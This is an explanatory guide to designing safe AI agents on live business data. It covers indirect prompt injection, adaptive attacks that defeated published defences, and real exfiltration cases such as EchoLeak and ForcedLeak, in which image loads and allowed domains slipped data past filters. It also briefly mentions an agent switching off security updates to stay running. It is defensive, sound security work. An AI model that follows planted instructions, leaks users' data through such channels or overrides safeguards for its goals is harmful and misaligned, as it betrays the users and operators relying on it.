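# Designing applications safely when AI agents are connected to live data and business systems

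## What changes when an AI agent works inside business systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little human input at each step. A tool is a function the agent may call, such as one that reads a support ticket, queries a database or sends an email. Companies now connect agents to the systems that hold their working records, such as mailboxes, ticket queues, customer databases and payment services. An agent with these connections that misreads a request may change the wrong customer's record or send a private file to a stranger, while a chatbot would give a bad answer.

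OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, counts software as an agent only if the language model controls the sequence of work. Simple chatbots and programs that use a model to sort reviews into positive and negative don't qualify, because the model doesn't direct what happens next.

### One support request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs an AI support agent. A customer who has moved files a ticket asking the shop to send future orders to a new address. A support employee tells the agent, "Handle ticket 4417." The employee is the user, and the shop, which set up the agent, is the operator.

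The agent reaches the ticket system through a connector, the component that links an agent to a business system or data source. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call external tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in late 2024 (*MCP-in-SoS*, 2026). In MCP terms, the connector is a server, a small program that offers a set of tools, and the agent's application contains a client that communicates with it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls the protocol the de facto standard for this job. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building on it (Model Context Protocol release announcement, 2026), though downloads are a poor measure of how many companies have working agents.

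When the agent starts, the client requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema that formally specifies the values the tool accepts. The application places these descriptions in the model's context window, the text the model can use when producing its next output. The window also holds the shop's standing instructions and the employee's request, but nothing from the customer yet.

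Now the model runs for the first time. It can't open the ticket system itself. It can only produce output, in this case a short structured request that names the ticket-reading tool and gives the number 4417. The client passes the request to the server, which fetches the ticket and returns the result, in the simplest case as a block of text. The application adds that text to the context window and runs the model again.

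On the second run, the input includes the customer's message, and the model requests a search for the shop's rules on address changes. A search tool finds the relevant help articles and adds them to the window. This is called retrieval, which means fetching passages from a store of documents or records so that the model can work from them instead of relying on what it learned in training. On the third run, the model requests the customer's record. On the fourth, it requests the update tool, with the customer number and new address as arguments, and the server writes the address into the database. On the fifth, it produces an ordinary message telling the employee that the job is done. The loop ends because that output contains no tool call. According to OpenAI, loops also commonly end because of an error or a limit on the number of turns.

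The ticket and the customer record are live data, meaning the agent fetches them while it works, they can change, and other people can write to them. A colleague might correct the same address by hand between the third run and the fourth. The ticket is also untrusted data, meaning content that someone other than the user and the operator could have written or altered. The customer, or somebody with access to the customer's account, wrote it. If customers type in their own names and delivery notes, those parts of the customer record are untrusted too, even though they are stored in the company's database.

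A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. This small task crosses at least three. First, the customer's words enter the ticket system through a public form. They then enter the model's context window, next to the shop's own instructions. Finally, the model sends the customer database a request that those words helped to shape.

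Three of the four tool calls only read something, but the fourth changed a record. Tools that make changes account for a growing share of use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute and sorted them into perception tools, reasoning tools and action tools, which act on the outside world. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Stein estimated use from package downloads and could not see whether anyone called the tools afterwards. Software development made up 90% of those downloads, so the trend describes coding agents much better than support desks.

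### How an ordinary program would do the same job

The shop could have automated address changes without an agent. A developer would write the sequence in advance: read the form, find the customer, check that the postcode exists, save the address, and send a confirmation. This program would call the same ticket system and database as the agent, but the customer's text would only fill a field. Barring a bug, nothing the customer types could add or reorder steps, because the code determines the control flow, meaning which actions happen and in what order.

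In an agent the control flow comes out of the model, one step at a time. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, writes the step compactly. At step *t* the agent takes in an observation *o*ₜ and retrieves relevant memory *m*ₜ, and the model then proposes an action:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here π stands for the model, and the line means that the proposed action is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the observation and the memory. In the shop's case, the observation on the second run is the customer's ticket, so text written by a stranger helps determine what the agent does next. The ordinary program prevents this. Because the action is a random draw, the same ticket may lead to different actions on different days. Earlier context can also change the action. In the NSA's example of a travel assistant, one agent might connect a request to an old email about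 holiday plans, while another treats it as a new query.

By the fifth run, the context window contains the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the employee's request, the customer's message, several help articles and some database fields, and the model reads all of it as text. An application can label the parts, but the model interprets the labels the same way it interprets everything else. MCP has kept no session between calls since its July 2026 version, so a server that needs to connect one call with the next returns an identifier, which also enters the window as text and which the model has to copy into the later request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, therefore advises servers to check the caller's authorisation every time such an identifier comes back, because knowing an identifier should not by itself grant access.

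The reason to build an agent is its flexibility. Customers write in free text, leave things out and ask for exceptions, and a set of rules that covers every case becomes too complicated to maintain. OpenAI says a deterministic program may be enough when the cases are regular.

Ordinary code can check an action after the model proposes it and before it runs. The loop that Xu describes includes a validation step like this before each tool call. How much the step catches depends on the information available to it. A schema can establish that the new address has a valid postcode, but not that the customer asked for the change. Xu also separates actions by how reversible they are, from read-only queries to payments, and would check the irreversible ones more.

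The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves much of the responsibility for security to whoever builds the application. Its specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but only recommends that there always be a person who can refuse a tool call. The protocol's own documentation, quoted by the NSA, states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Two agents that follow the same standard can therefore differ widely in how much harm a bad request can do.

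### Failures with an attacker and failures without one

Ticket 4417 could lead the agent to change the address on the wrong customer's account in two ways. A thief could write the ticket and include text that makes the model depart from its task, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the ticket could come from an honest customer who shares a name with someone else, and the model could pick the wrong record, sending that other person's next order to a stranger's house. In both cases, the database ends up with the same kind of error, and the log records an authorised agent making an authorised call.

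Stein cites real cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stein also lists failures that needed no attacker, in which agents in live use deleted databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

A filter that looks for malicious instructions doesn't help against an honest mistake. Better accuracy on ordinary tickets may do little against someone who writes a ticket to deceive the model. Limits on the tools work against both. Stein argues that the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the tools determine whether the misbehaviour does damage outside the conversation. An agent that can read addresses but has no tool for changing them cannot misdirect a parcel, whatever the ticket contains and however badly the model reads it. It could still give the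 employee a wrong answer, and the employee could act on it.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). The agencies were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies treat agents as IT systems that should be covered by a company's existing security practice, and they sort the risks into five categories, each with an invented scenario.

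Privilege risks come from the access an agent is given. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, and can alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

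Design and configuration risks come from the way people assemble the system. Suppose a shop uses an agent to sort support tickets and call internal tools for account information. The shop adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access once, at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on the old permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

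Behaviour risks arise when agents act in ways nobody intended. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as long as possible switches off security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. If one agent produces a false output and the next accepts it as fact, the error spreads. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to trace an error to its source. If separate agents plan a payment, look up the details and execute it, and the payment is wrong, fragmented logs may not show which agent caused the error.

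The categories are based on where the weakness lies, so each can include failures with or without an attacker. Behaviour risks, for example, include both the skipped updates and prompt injection. The categories also overlap, since the support-ticket scenario involves excessive access as much as configuration. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't report how often any of these failures occur, so the list is useful for checking a design for omissions but not for judging which failure is most likely.

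In the introduction, the agencies bluntly advise that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They add that no agent should ever have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and that dropping a low-value process may be safer than handing it to an agent. Taken strictly, this advice excludes much of what vendors recommend. OpenAI lists refund approvals, home insurance claims and supplier security reviews among the first workflows to consider because they call for judgement. Even the shop's routine address change is a doubtful case, because it involves personal data and determines where goods go. The agencies seem to expect some readers to go further than they advise, since the same document recommends human approval, as well as agreement among several agents, for "high stakes actions".

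Many organisations are already testing that limit. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 52% of financial services firms were experimenting with agentic AI. The survey covered 628 organisations, of which 352 were financial firms and the rest AI vendors and regulators. Some of these experiments may stay within the limit, since a bank can try out an agent on harmless internal notes. The survey also suggests that most of the industry's AI use is in back-office work such as software engineering and data management. But around 21% of firms had taken agents past the pilot stage, according to *An eye on AI in financial services*, an account of the findings by the law firm Burges Salmon. Probably not all of those agents are doing low-risk, non-sensitive work, because financial firms' records are largely about other people's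 money and personal details.

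## Instructions hidden in data, and why detection does not stop them all

A thief who plants instructions to the model in ticket 4417 is using prompt injection, which is text that makes a model reading it depart from its intended task. Security writers call this form indirect because the thief has no access to the agent and only writes something that the agent later processes. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as possible carriers. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions to the model. Agents that work on live data face mainly the indirect form, since anybody who can send the company an email can try it.

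In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C's definition of prompt injection places the fault with developers. They put outsiders' text into the same prompt as their commands to the model, and then rely on the answer as though the model had kept the two firmly apart.

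### Jailbreaks, exploits and false records

In a jailbreak, the user works against the company that made the model, usually to get harmful information out of it, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second* and add that injections tend to harm particular people, for example by leaking their files, deleting their data or sending unauthorised emails. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection against injections, because the requested action can be harmless in itself. The shop's agent changes delivery addresses all day, and only the circumstances make a particular change wrong.

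A supplier can patch the programming error behind a software exploit, but there is no such error to patch when instructions hidden in a ticket mislead the agent. The ticket system, the connector and the database all work as their developers intended, and the model's tool call has the correct form.

A ticket can also be false without containing any instruction to the model. If a customer lies about living at an address and the agent saves it, the agent has done its intended task with false information. A single text can be both a false record and an injection. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one text that got past a detector looked like a routine note about company policy and made a destructive step seem to be part of the user's own request.

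### Why the model can't keep instructions and data apart

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text converted into numbers. The shop's application turns the whole context window, including the ticket, into one sequence of tokens. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and this repeats until the output is complete. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'", and the same computation runs over the whole sequence.

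The labels that mark each part as the operator's, the user's or the model's own are tokens too. Training makes a model likely to give the operator's text more weight, but nothing in the software enforces this. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, reports that research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell confirms that models can't reliably separate privileged text from untrusted text. The results also suggest that a text's style affects how a model treats it. If so, a ticket written like operator instructions could gain some of their influence.

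Many security professionals compare hidden instructions to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query most business databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a customer's entry into a line of SQL, a carefully written entry can end the value early and add a command, which the database then runs. The standard fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with an empty slot, and the database works out what the query does before the customer's entry fills the slot. Because the query's structure is already fixed, the database treats the entry as a value, whatever characters it contains.

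David C accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, since in both attacks data ends up acting as an instruction, but objects that the same fix doesn't carry over. Parameterised queries set the instructions before the data arrives, and a language model has no such stage. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. A web developer who relies on the comparison may look for an equivalent fix, buy a product that claims to provide it, and stop worrying about prompt injection.

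This argument concerns how current models process text, and it doesn't prove that every future model must have the same weakness. The comparison also still has some value for the application around the model, where ordinary code can set the structure of a task in advance. David C's proposal also leads toward safeguards in the application, because it treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will remain confusable, so the designer should limit what it can do when confused. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

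Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults spread only after about a decade of data leaks. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build generative AI into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

### Training, marking and detection

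Model makers train models to rank instructions by source. They collect examples in which a low-ranked text, such as a tool result, conflicts with what the operator or user asked for, and they reward the model for following the higher-ranked instruction. Some researchers also train on known injection attacks. This protection applies to every ticket and requires no work from the application developer. But the model learns a tendency from examples, and no one can list in advance which texts will make it fail.

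Application developers can also mark the untrusted text. Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, uses special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which parts to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task when a ticket is long. David C reports that even wrapping outside content in simple tags can help. These methods take little effort to add and lower the chance that the model follows a hidden instruction, but they can't guarantee that it won't.

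A detector is a separate program that classifies text as safe or suspicious, either before the model receives it or after the model produces its output. Most detectors are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. The simplest detector is a list of forbidden phrases, which David C warns against because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

A detector must also avoid flagging too many genuine tickets. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 tickets a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Each day it will stop 9 attacks, miss 1 and delay about 100 genuine customers. A stricter detector could catch more attacks, but it would delay more customers. The tradeoff is worse for attacks that resemble normal business notes, because a detector can't flag them without also flagging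 many real notes.

Two research systems try to avoid the problem by observing how a model behaves on the text. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat and tells it to ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it, and the system rejects the text. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request for a summary in its place. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from the data, because the second request gave no reason for it. Both methods depend partly on the attacker not knowing how the check works.

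### AgentDojo and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used test for comparing defences. It puts an agent in a simulated workplace with tools such as calendars, files and chat channels. Each security test combines an ordinary user request with a hidden instruction in the data the agent will fetch. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction, for example by inviting an outsider to a private workspace. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attack succeeds.

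Defences can look very good against the ready-made attacks that come with AgentDojo. When Nasr and colleagues ran these attacks, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, was 2%. But a real attacker who fails will try something else. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller groups, also tested what happens when attackers do this.

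The researchers attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. In every automated attack, a program proposed candidate texts, measured how close each came to success, and used the better ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model wrote variations on the most successful texts. In another, the attacking model was trained through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for higher scores. A third version, which used the defended model's internal calculations to guide the search, was less reliable. More than 500 people also tried to beat defences by hand in a competition. The researchers checked the successful attacks manually to make sure that the scoring software hadn't counted failures as successes.

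Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% |
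| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were defences against jailbreaks, and the attacks beat them in 96% to 100% of cases. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used each defence's original test where they could, and some tests were easier for the attacker than others. StruQ's test only required the attacker to make the model print a fixed phrase, which is much easier than getting an agent to complete several tool calls.

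Human competitors did even better than the automated search. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans beat every scenario, though a scenario counted as beaten if any one of them succeeded. The competitors produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

The study's conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked a detector they used its confidence score to guide the search. A thief writing to a shop's ticket queue gets no such score and may not find out whether the message worked. However, many detectors can be downloaded, so a thief can practise on a private copy before writing to the shop. The human competitors also had only limited information about the systems they attacked. It seems reasonable to treat the rates as what a determined attacker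 could achieve with preparation, while a casual attacker using a phrase copied from a website would do much worse.

Detectors remain useful against that second kind of attacker. Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited part of a larger defence because they are easy to install and block crude attempts. But stacking several did not solve the problem in the tests. The team also notes that a test can show that a defence fails but can't prove that it works, since a better attack may exist. The same limit applies to every figure a vendor publishes.

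### Where current models stand

The adaptive study used older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. Model makers have since worked on the problem and begun to publish more detailed results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

VentureBeat reports prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure had reached 78.6%. Safeguards lowered that last figure to 57.1%. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that clicks through web pages.

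Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the system card, it rates Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as broadly comparable to its recent predecessors in resisting attacks on agents. It also reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios, attackers with 200 tries got through in about one scenario out of 244. If it is the share of individual attempts, the protection is much weaker, as the arithmetic below shows. Anthropic has since updated the model, most recently in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the June figures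 apply to an older version.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports two scores that OpenAI published in October for its GPT-6 Sol model. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its ranking of instructions, but only 97.13% of indirect injections. It therefore failed to resist 0.01% of direct attempts and 2.87% of indirect injections, and the higher rate applies to agents that read other people's text.

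Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears to be hard to attack with most public tests. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against that model. The benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one confirmed success shows that a model isn't immune. These results don't support a ranking of the three companies, because the tests, attackers and number of attempts all differ.

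### What a small failure rate means over many attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* attempts fail. If *p* = 0.41%, the coding figure for Fable 5 (assuming that figure counts individual attempts), the attacker has a 4% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, about 34% in 100, 56% in 200 and over 98% in 1,000. With *p* = 2.87%, the failure rate for GPT-6 Sol, the attacker's chance passes 50% on the 24th attempt and reaches about 95% by the 100th, and sending a shop a hundred tickets costs almost nothing.

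Real attempts are rarely independent, however, and the formula can be far off, as the Opus 4.6 results show. With a single-attempt success rate of 17.8%, the formula puts the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once above 78.6% by the eighth attempt and near 100% long before the 200th. In the actual test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. A likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks could never succeed in 21.4% of the situations tested, and each attempt had a 22.6% chance in the rest. The average for one attempt would be 17.8%, and the total would level off at 78.6%. The situations in Anthropic's test may not have divided so sharply, but whenever *p* varies between situations, using its average in the formula overstates the danger of repeated attempts.

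An attacker who learns from each failure, however, will write better texts over time, so a success rate measured on first attempts understates the risk from the hundredth attempt. Nasr and colleagues' attacks worked this way and raised success rates from 1% or 2% to above 95%.

Many companies can also be vulnerable to the same attack. If a thousand shops use the same model with similar instructions, a text that misleads one agent will probably mislead many of the others. The risk to a single shop may look small in most months, but a successful attack can hit a large part of the industry on the same day.

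Failed attempts can also help defenders. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and that the early failures may leave traces such as rejected tool calls. A shop that logs these and blocks the sender after the third suspicious ticket has reduced *n*, which may be easier than reducing *p*. This only helps if the shop can see the failures, and a thief who practises on a private copy of the system may need to send only one ticket.

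### Attacks outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests measure how likely an attempted attack is to succeed, but a company's risk also depends on how many people try. The public evidence on how many try is mostly individual cases. David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection attacks in systems that use generative AI, and that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first for applications built on language models. Developers can use that ranking to decide what to consider first, but it doesn't measure how often attacks occur.

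Some attacks have caused real losses, as in Stein's examples of criminals who manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injected message leak data without any action by the user, and an IBM estimate that breaches from prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. That average covers only the breaches that companies noticed and counted, so a shop can't use it to estimate how likely it is to suffer one.

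Successful injections are hard to count because they can leave the same log entries as normal work. The shop may learn of the attack only when a customer complains about a missing parcel, and even then it may blame a typing mistake. Failed attempts are even harder to count, because an agent that ignores a hidden instruction and completes its task may leave no sign of it.

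## Which combinations of access are dangerous

Some hidden instructions will get past any detector, and the harm they do depends on what the agent can access. If the shop's agent can open every customer record and email strangers, hidden instructions in a single ticket could make it send the whole customer list to an attacker. Two short published rules describe which combinations of access designers should avoid.

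### The lethal trifecta

The first rule comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way of communicating with the outside world that could carry the data to a thief. Security specialists call this exfiltration, meaning the movement of private data to someone who should not have it. The argument has three premises:

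1. A model may follow instructions in any text it reads, including a thief's.
2. A model that follows a thief's instructions can use all the access the agent has.
3. To steal data this way, a thief needs an agent that reads the thief's text, holds data worth stealing, and has some route for sending it out.

The first two premises imply that a thief can sometimes get data out of an agent with all three capabilities. The third implies that removing any one capability blocks the theft. This second conclusion is firmer because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. For example, if nothing the agent does can reach an outsider, no wording of a ticket will get data out. That is why Willison prefers removing a capability to buying a detector.

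The argument assumes that the designer knows which capabilities the agent has, but it is easy to miss some of the ways it can send data out. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show a link for the user to click. Loading an image can send data out because the browser requests the image from an address, and the address can contain text. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the text, even if no picture appears. An agent with no email tool can therefore leak data by including an image in its answer.

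A single connector may also supply all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also create pull requests (proposed code changes) where outsiders could read them.

By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 reports of this kind of theft since April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. Researchers regularly report such flaws, so the list is better evidence of how often products contain the combination than of how often thieves exploit it. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the channel that sent data out.

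### Meta's Rule of Two

The technology company Meta published its own version four months later. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the lethal trifecta and on a similarly named rule for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
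- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent changes state when it makes a lasting change to something, such as a database record or a booking. A session lasts until the agent starts a fresh context window. An agent that needs all three properties in one session may run only under supervision, which means human approval or another reliable check.

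The rules differ mainly in C. The lethal trifecta covers only data theft, as its inventor acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), where he praises Meta for including changes of state. The thief who wrote ticket 4417 wants a parcel, and can get it without data leaving the shop. The table applies both rules to versions of the shop's agent, assuming that it answers the employee in plain text and that customers can't see what it writes in the database.

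| What the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets and customer records | Two of three | Two of three (A, B) |
| Read tickets and customer records, change addresses | Two of three | All three |
| Read tickets and customer records, email anyone | All three | All three |
| Read customer records and notes that only staff can write, change addresses | One of three | Two of three (B, C) |

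The agent that handled ticket 4417 is in the second row. Only Meta's rule would require someone to approve its address change. If customers could view their records online, however, the agent might leak data through a change of state, by copying one customer's details into another's record.

Meta's B is also broader, since it includes sensitive systems that hold no private data. Meta counts properties per session, so the same software can be acceptable in one session but not another.

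Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. To remove A, the developer could let it process emails only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. To remove B, the developer could run it in a test environment with no sensitive data. To remove C, the developer could limit new emails to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. The first and third designs narrow a capability without removing it, so the protection depends on who counts as trusted; for example, an attacker who takes over a close friend's mailbox gets past the limit on senders.

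### EchoLeak: an assistant that could not send email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider's email leak that material. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak*. Copilot could read whatever the employee could open, and its searches retrieved outsiders' emails along with internal documents. It had no tool for sending email, but data could leave through images that the chat window loaded automatically. The employee could trigger the leak just by asking Copilot a routine work question.

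Microsoft already used software to remove outside links from Copilot's answers. It also used a content security policy, which lists the domains a page may load material from, to block images from unknown sites. But the link filter missed some links, and the list of allowed domains included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser contacted only this service, which passed the data on.

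Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from content that comes from outside. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from what Copilot reads in some contexts. This keeps untrusted content from reaching Copilot, but Copilot may then miss relevant information.

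A designer who checked Copilot's tools against either rule would probably have found only two of the three capabilities, because none of the tools sent anything out. The designer would have caught the problem only by counting the chat window as part of the agent.

### ForcedLeak: an allowed domain that had expired

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work on a company's sales and customer records. In the ForcedLeak flaw, the untrusted content came through a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about an enquiry, the agent read the submitted text, and it could also look up other people's records. Data could again leave through an image. Salesforce allowed images only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers from Noma Security registered it and, as Willison recounts, showed that customer data would arrive in their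 server's logs.

By 8 September 2025 Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun blocking its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. This closed the image channel, but Agentforce could still read both strangers' enquiries and private records.

Other channels turned up within a year. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes PipeLeak, a flaw in which text from a public form could make Agentforce email customer data to outsiders. Claw Times reports that Salesforce then made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. In September, Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (2026) reported SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that exposed customer data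 through the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. A company that relies on closing outward channels has to find all of them, because an attacker can steal data through any one it misses.

### Copilot Cowork: a message to the user's own inbox

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork carries out office tasks with the user's permissions. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could trick Cowork into leaking the user's files. The untrusted content in this attack is a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, which users often find online and upload. The private data is whatever the user can open in Microsoft 365.

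Cowork sent messages to the user's own account without approval, although Microsoft's documentation states that it asks for permission before sending an email or a Teams message. These messages could contain images from outside sites, which loaded when the user opened the message. The agent could also create download links that worked for anyone who had them, so it could give away a large file by leaking one short link.

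The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, which shows that the weakness was real, but five trials are too few for a precise success rate. When the testers selected the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, instead of letting Cowork switch between it and a smaller one, the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

PromptArmor presents this as a risk in the product's design, not a specific bug, and describes no fix by Microsoft. PromptArmor recommends cutting excessive permissions and points to a setting that lets administrators block downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Users can then view the affected files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

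Cowork's design also exposes a weakness in one of Meta's suggestions for Email-Bot, which is to let it write to trusted recipients without approval. Displaying the message in the user's own inbox, which seems as trustworthy as a recipient can be, still sent a request to the thief's server.

### What vendors' fixes leave in place

A list of allowed domains controls where a request goes first, but not necessarily who ends up with the data. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that one click by the user was enough to expose emails, login codes and private files. According to Collab365's *SearchLeak puts Copilot review habits under new pressure*, the data left through an image request and Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure. TechRadar reports that the request used Microsoft's Bing search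 engine to get past the content security policy. EchoLeak had used Teams in a similar way. The list for Claude Cowork, a similar office agent from Anthropic, allowed Anthropic's own service, and Willison describes how PromptArmor got the agent to upload files there to an attacker's account.

Some fixes leave the dangerous combination of access in place. In 2025 the security company Zenity reported that an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio could leak data, and Microsoft responded with a fix within two months. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* concludes from its own tests that the fix was mainly a detector for malicious text. The original attack texts stopped working, but an attacker could look for new wording that the detector would miss.

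### Objections and replies

Many useful agents seem to need all three capabilities. An agent that answers customers by email has to read their messages, look up their orders and write back. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people underestimate how many uses would be restricted if agents could not combine all three. Meta concedes that its rule fits some uses people want badly, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

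The usual solution is to restrict one capability until data theft is no longer worthwhile. If the shop's agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote, and reply only to the address on that account, a thief who writes from their own account learns nothing new. Willison thinks the agent's ability to send data out is the easiest capability to restrict without making the agent much less useful. He approves of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which has let ChatGPT users limit outgoing network requests since June 2026. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functions.

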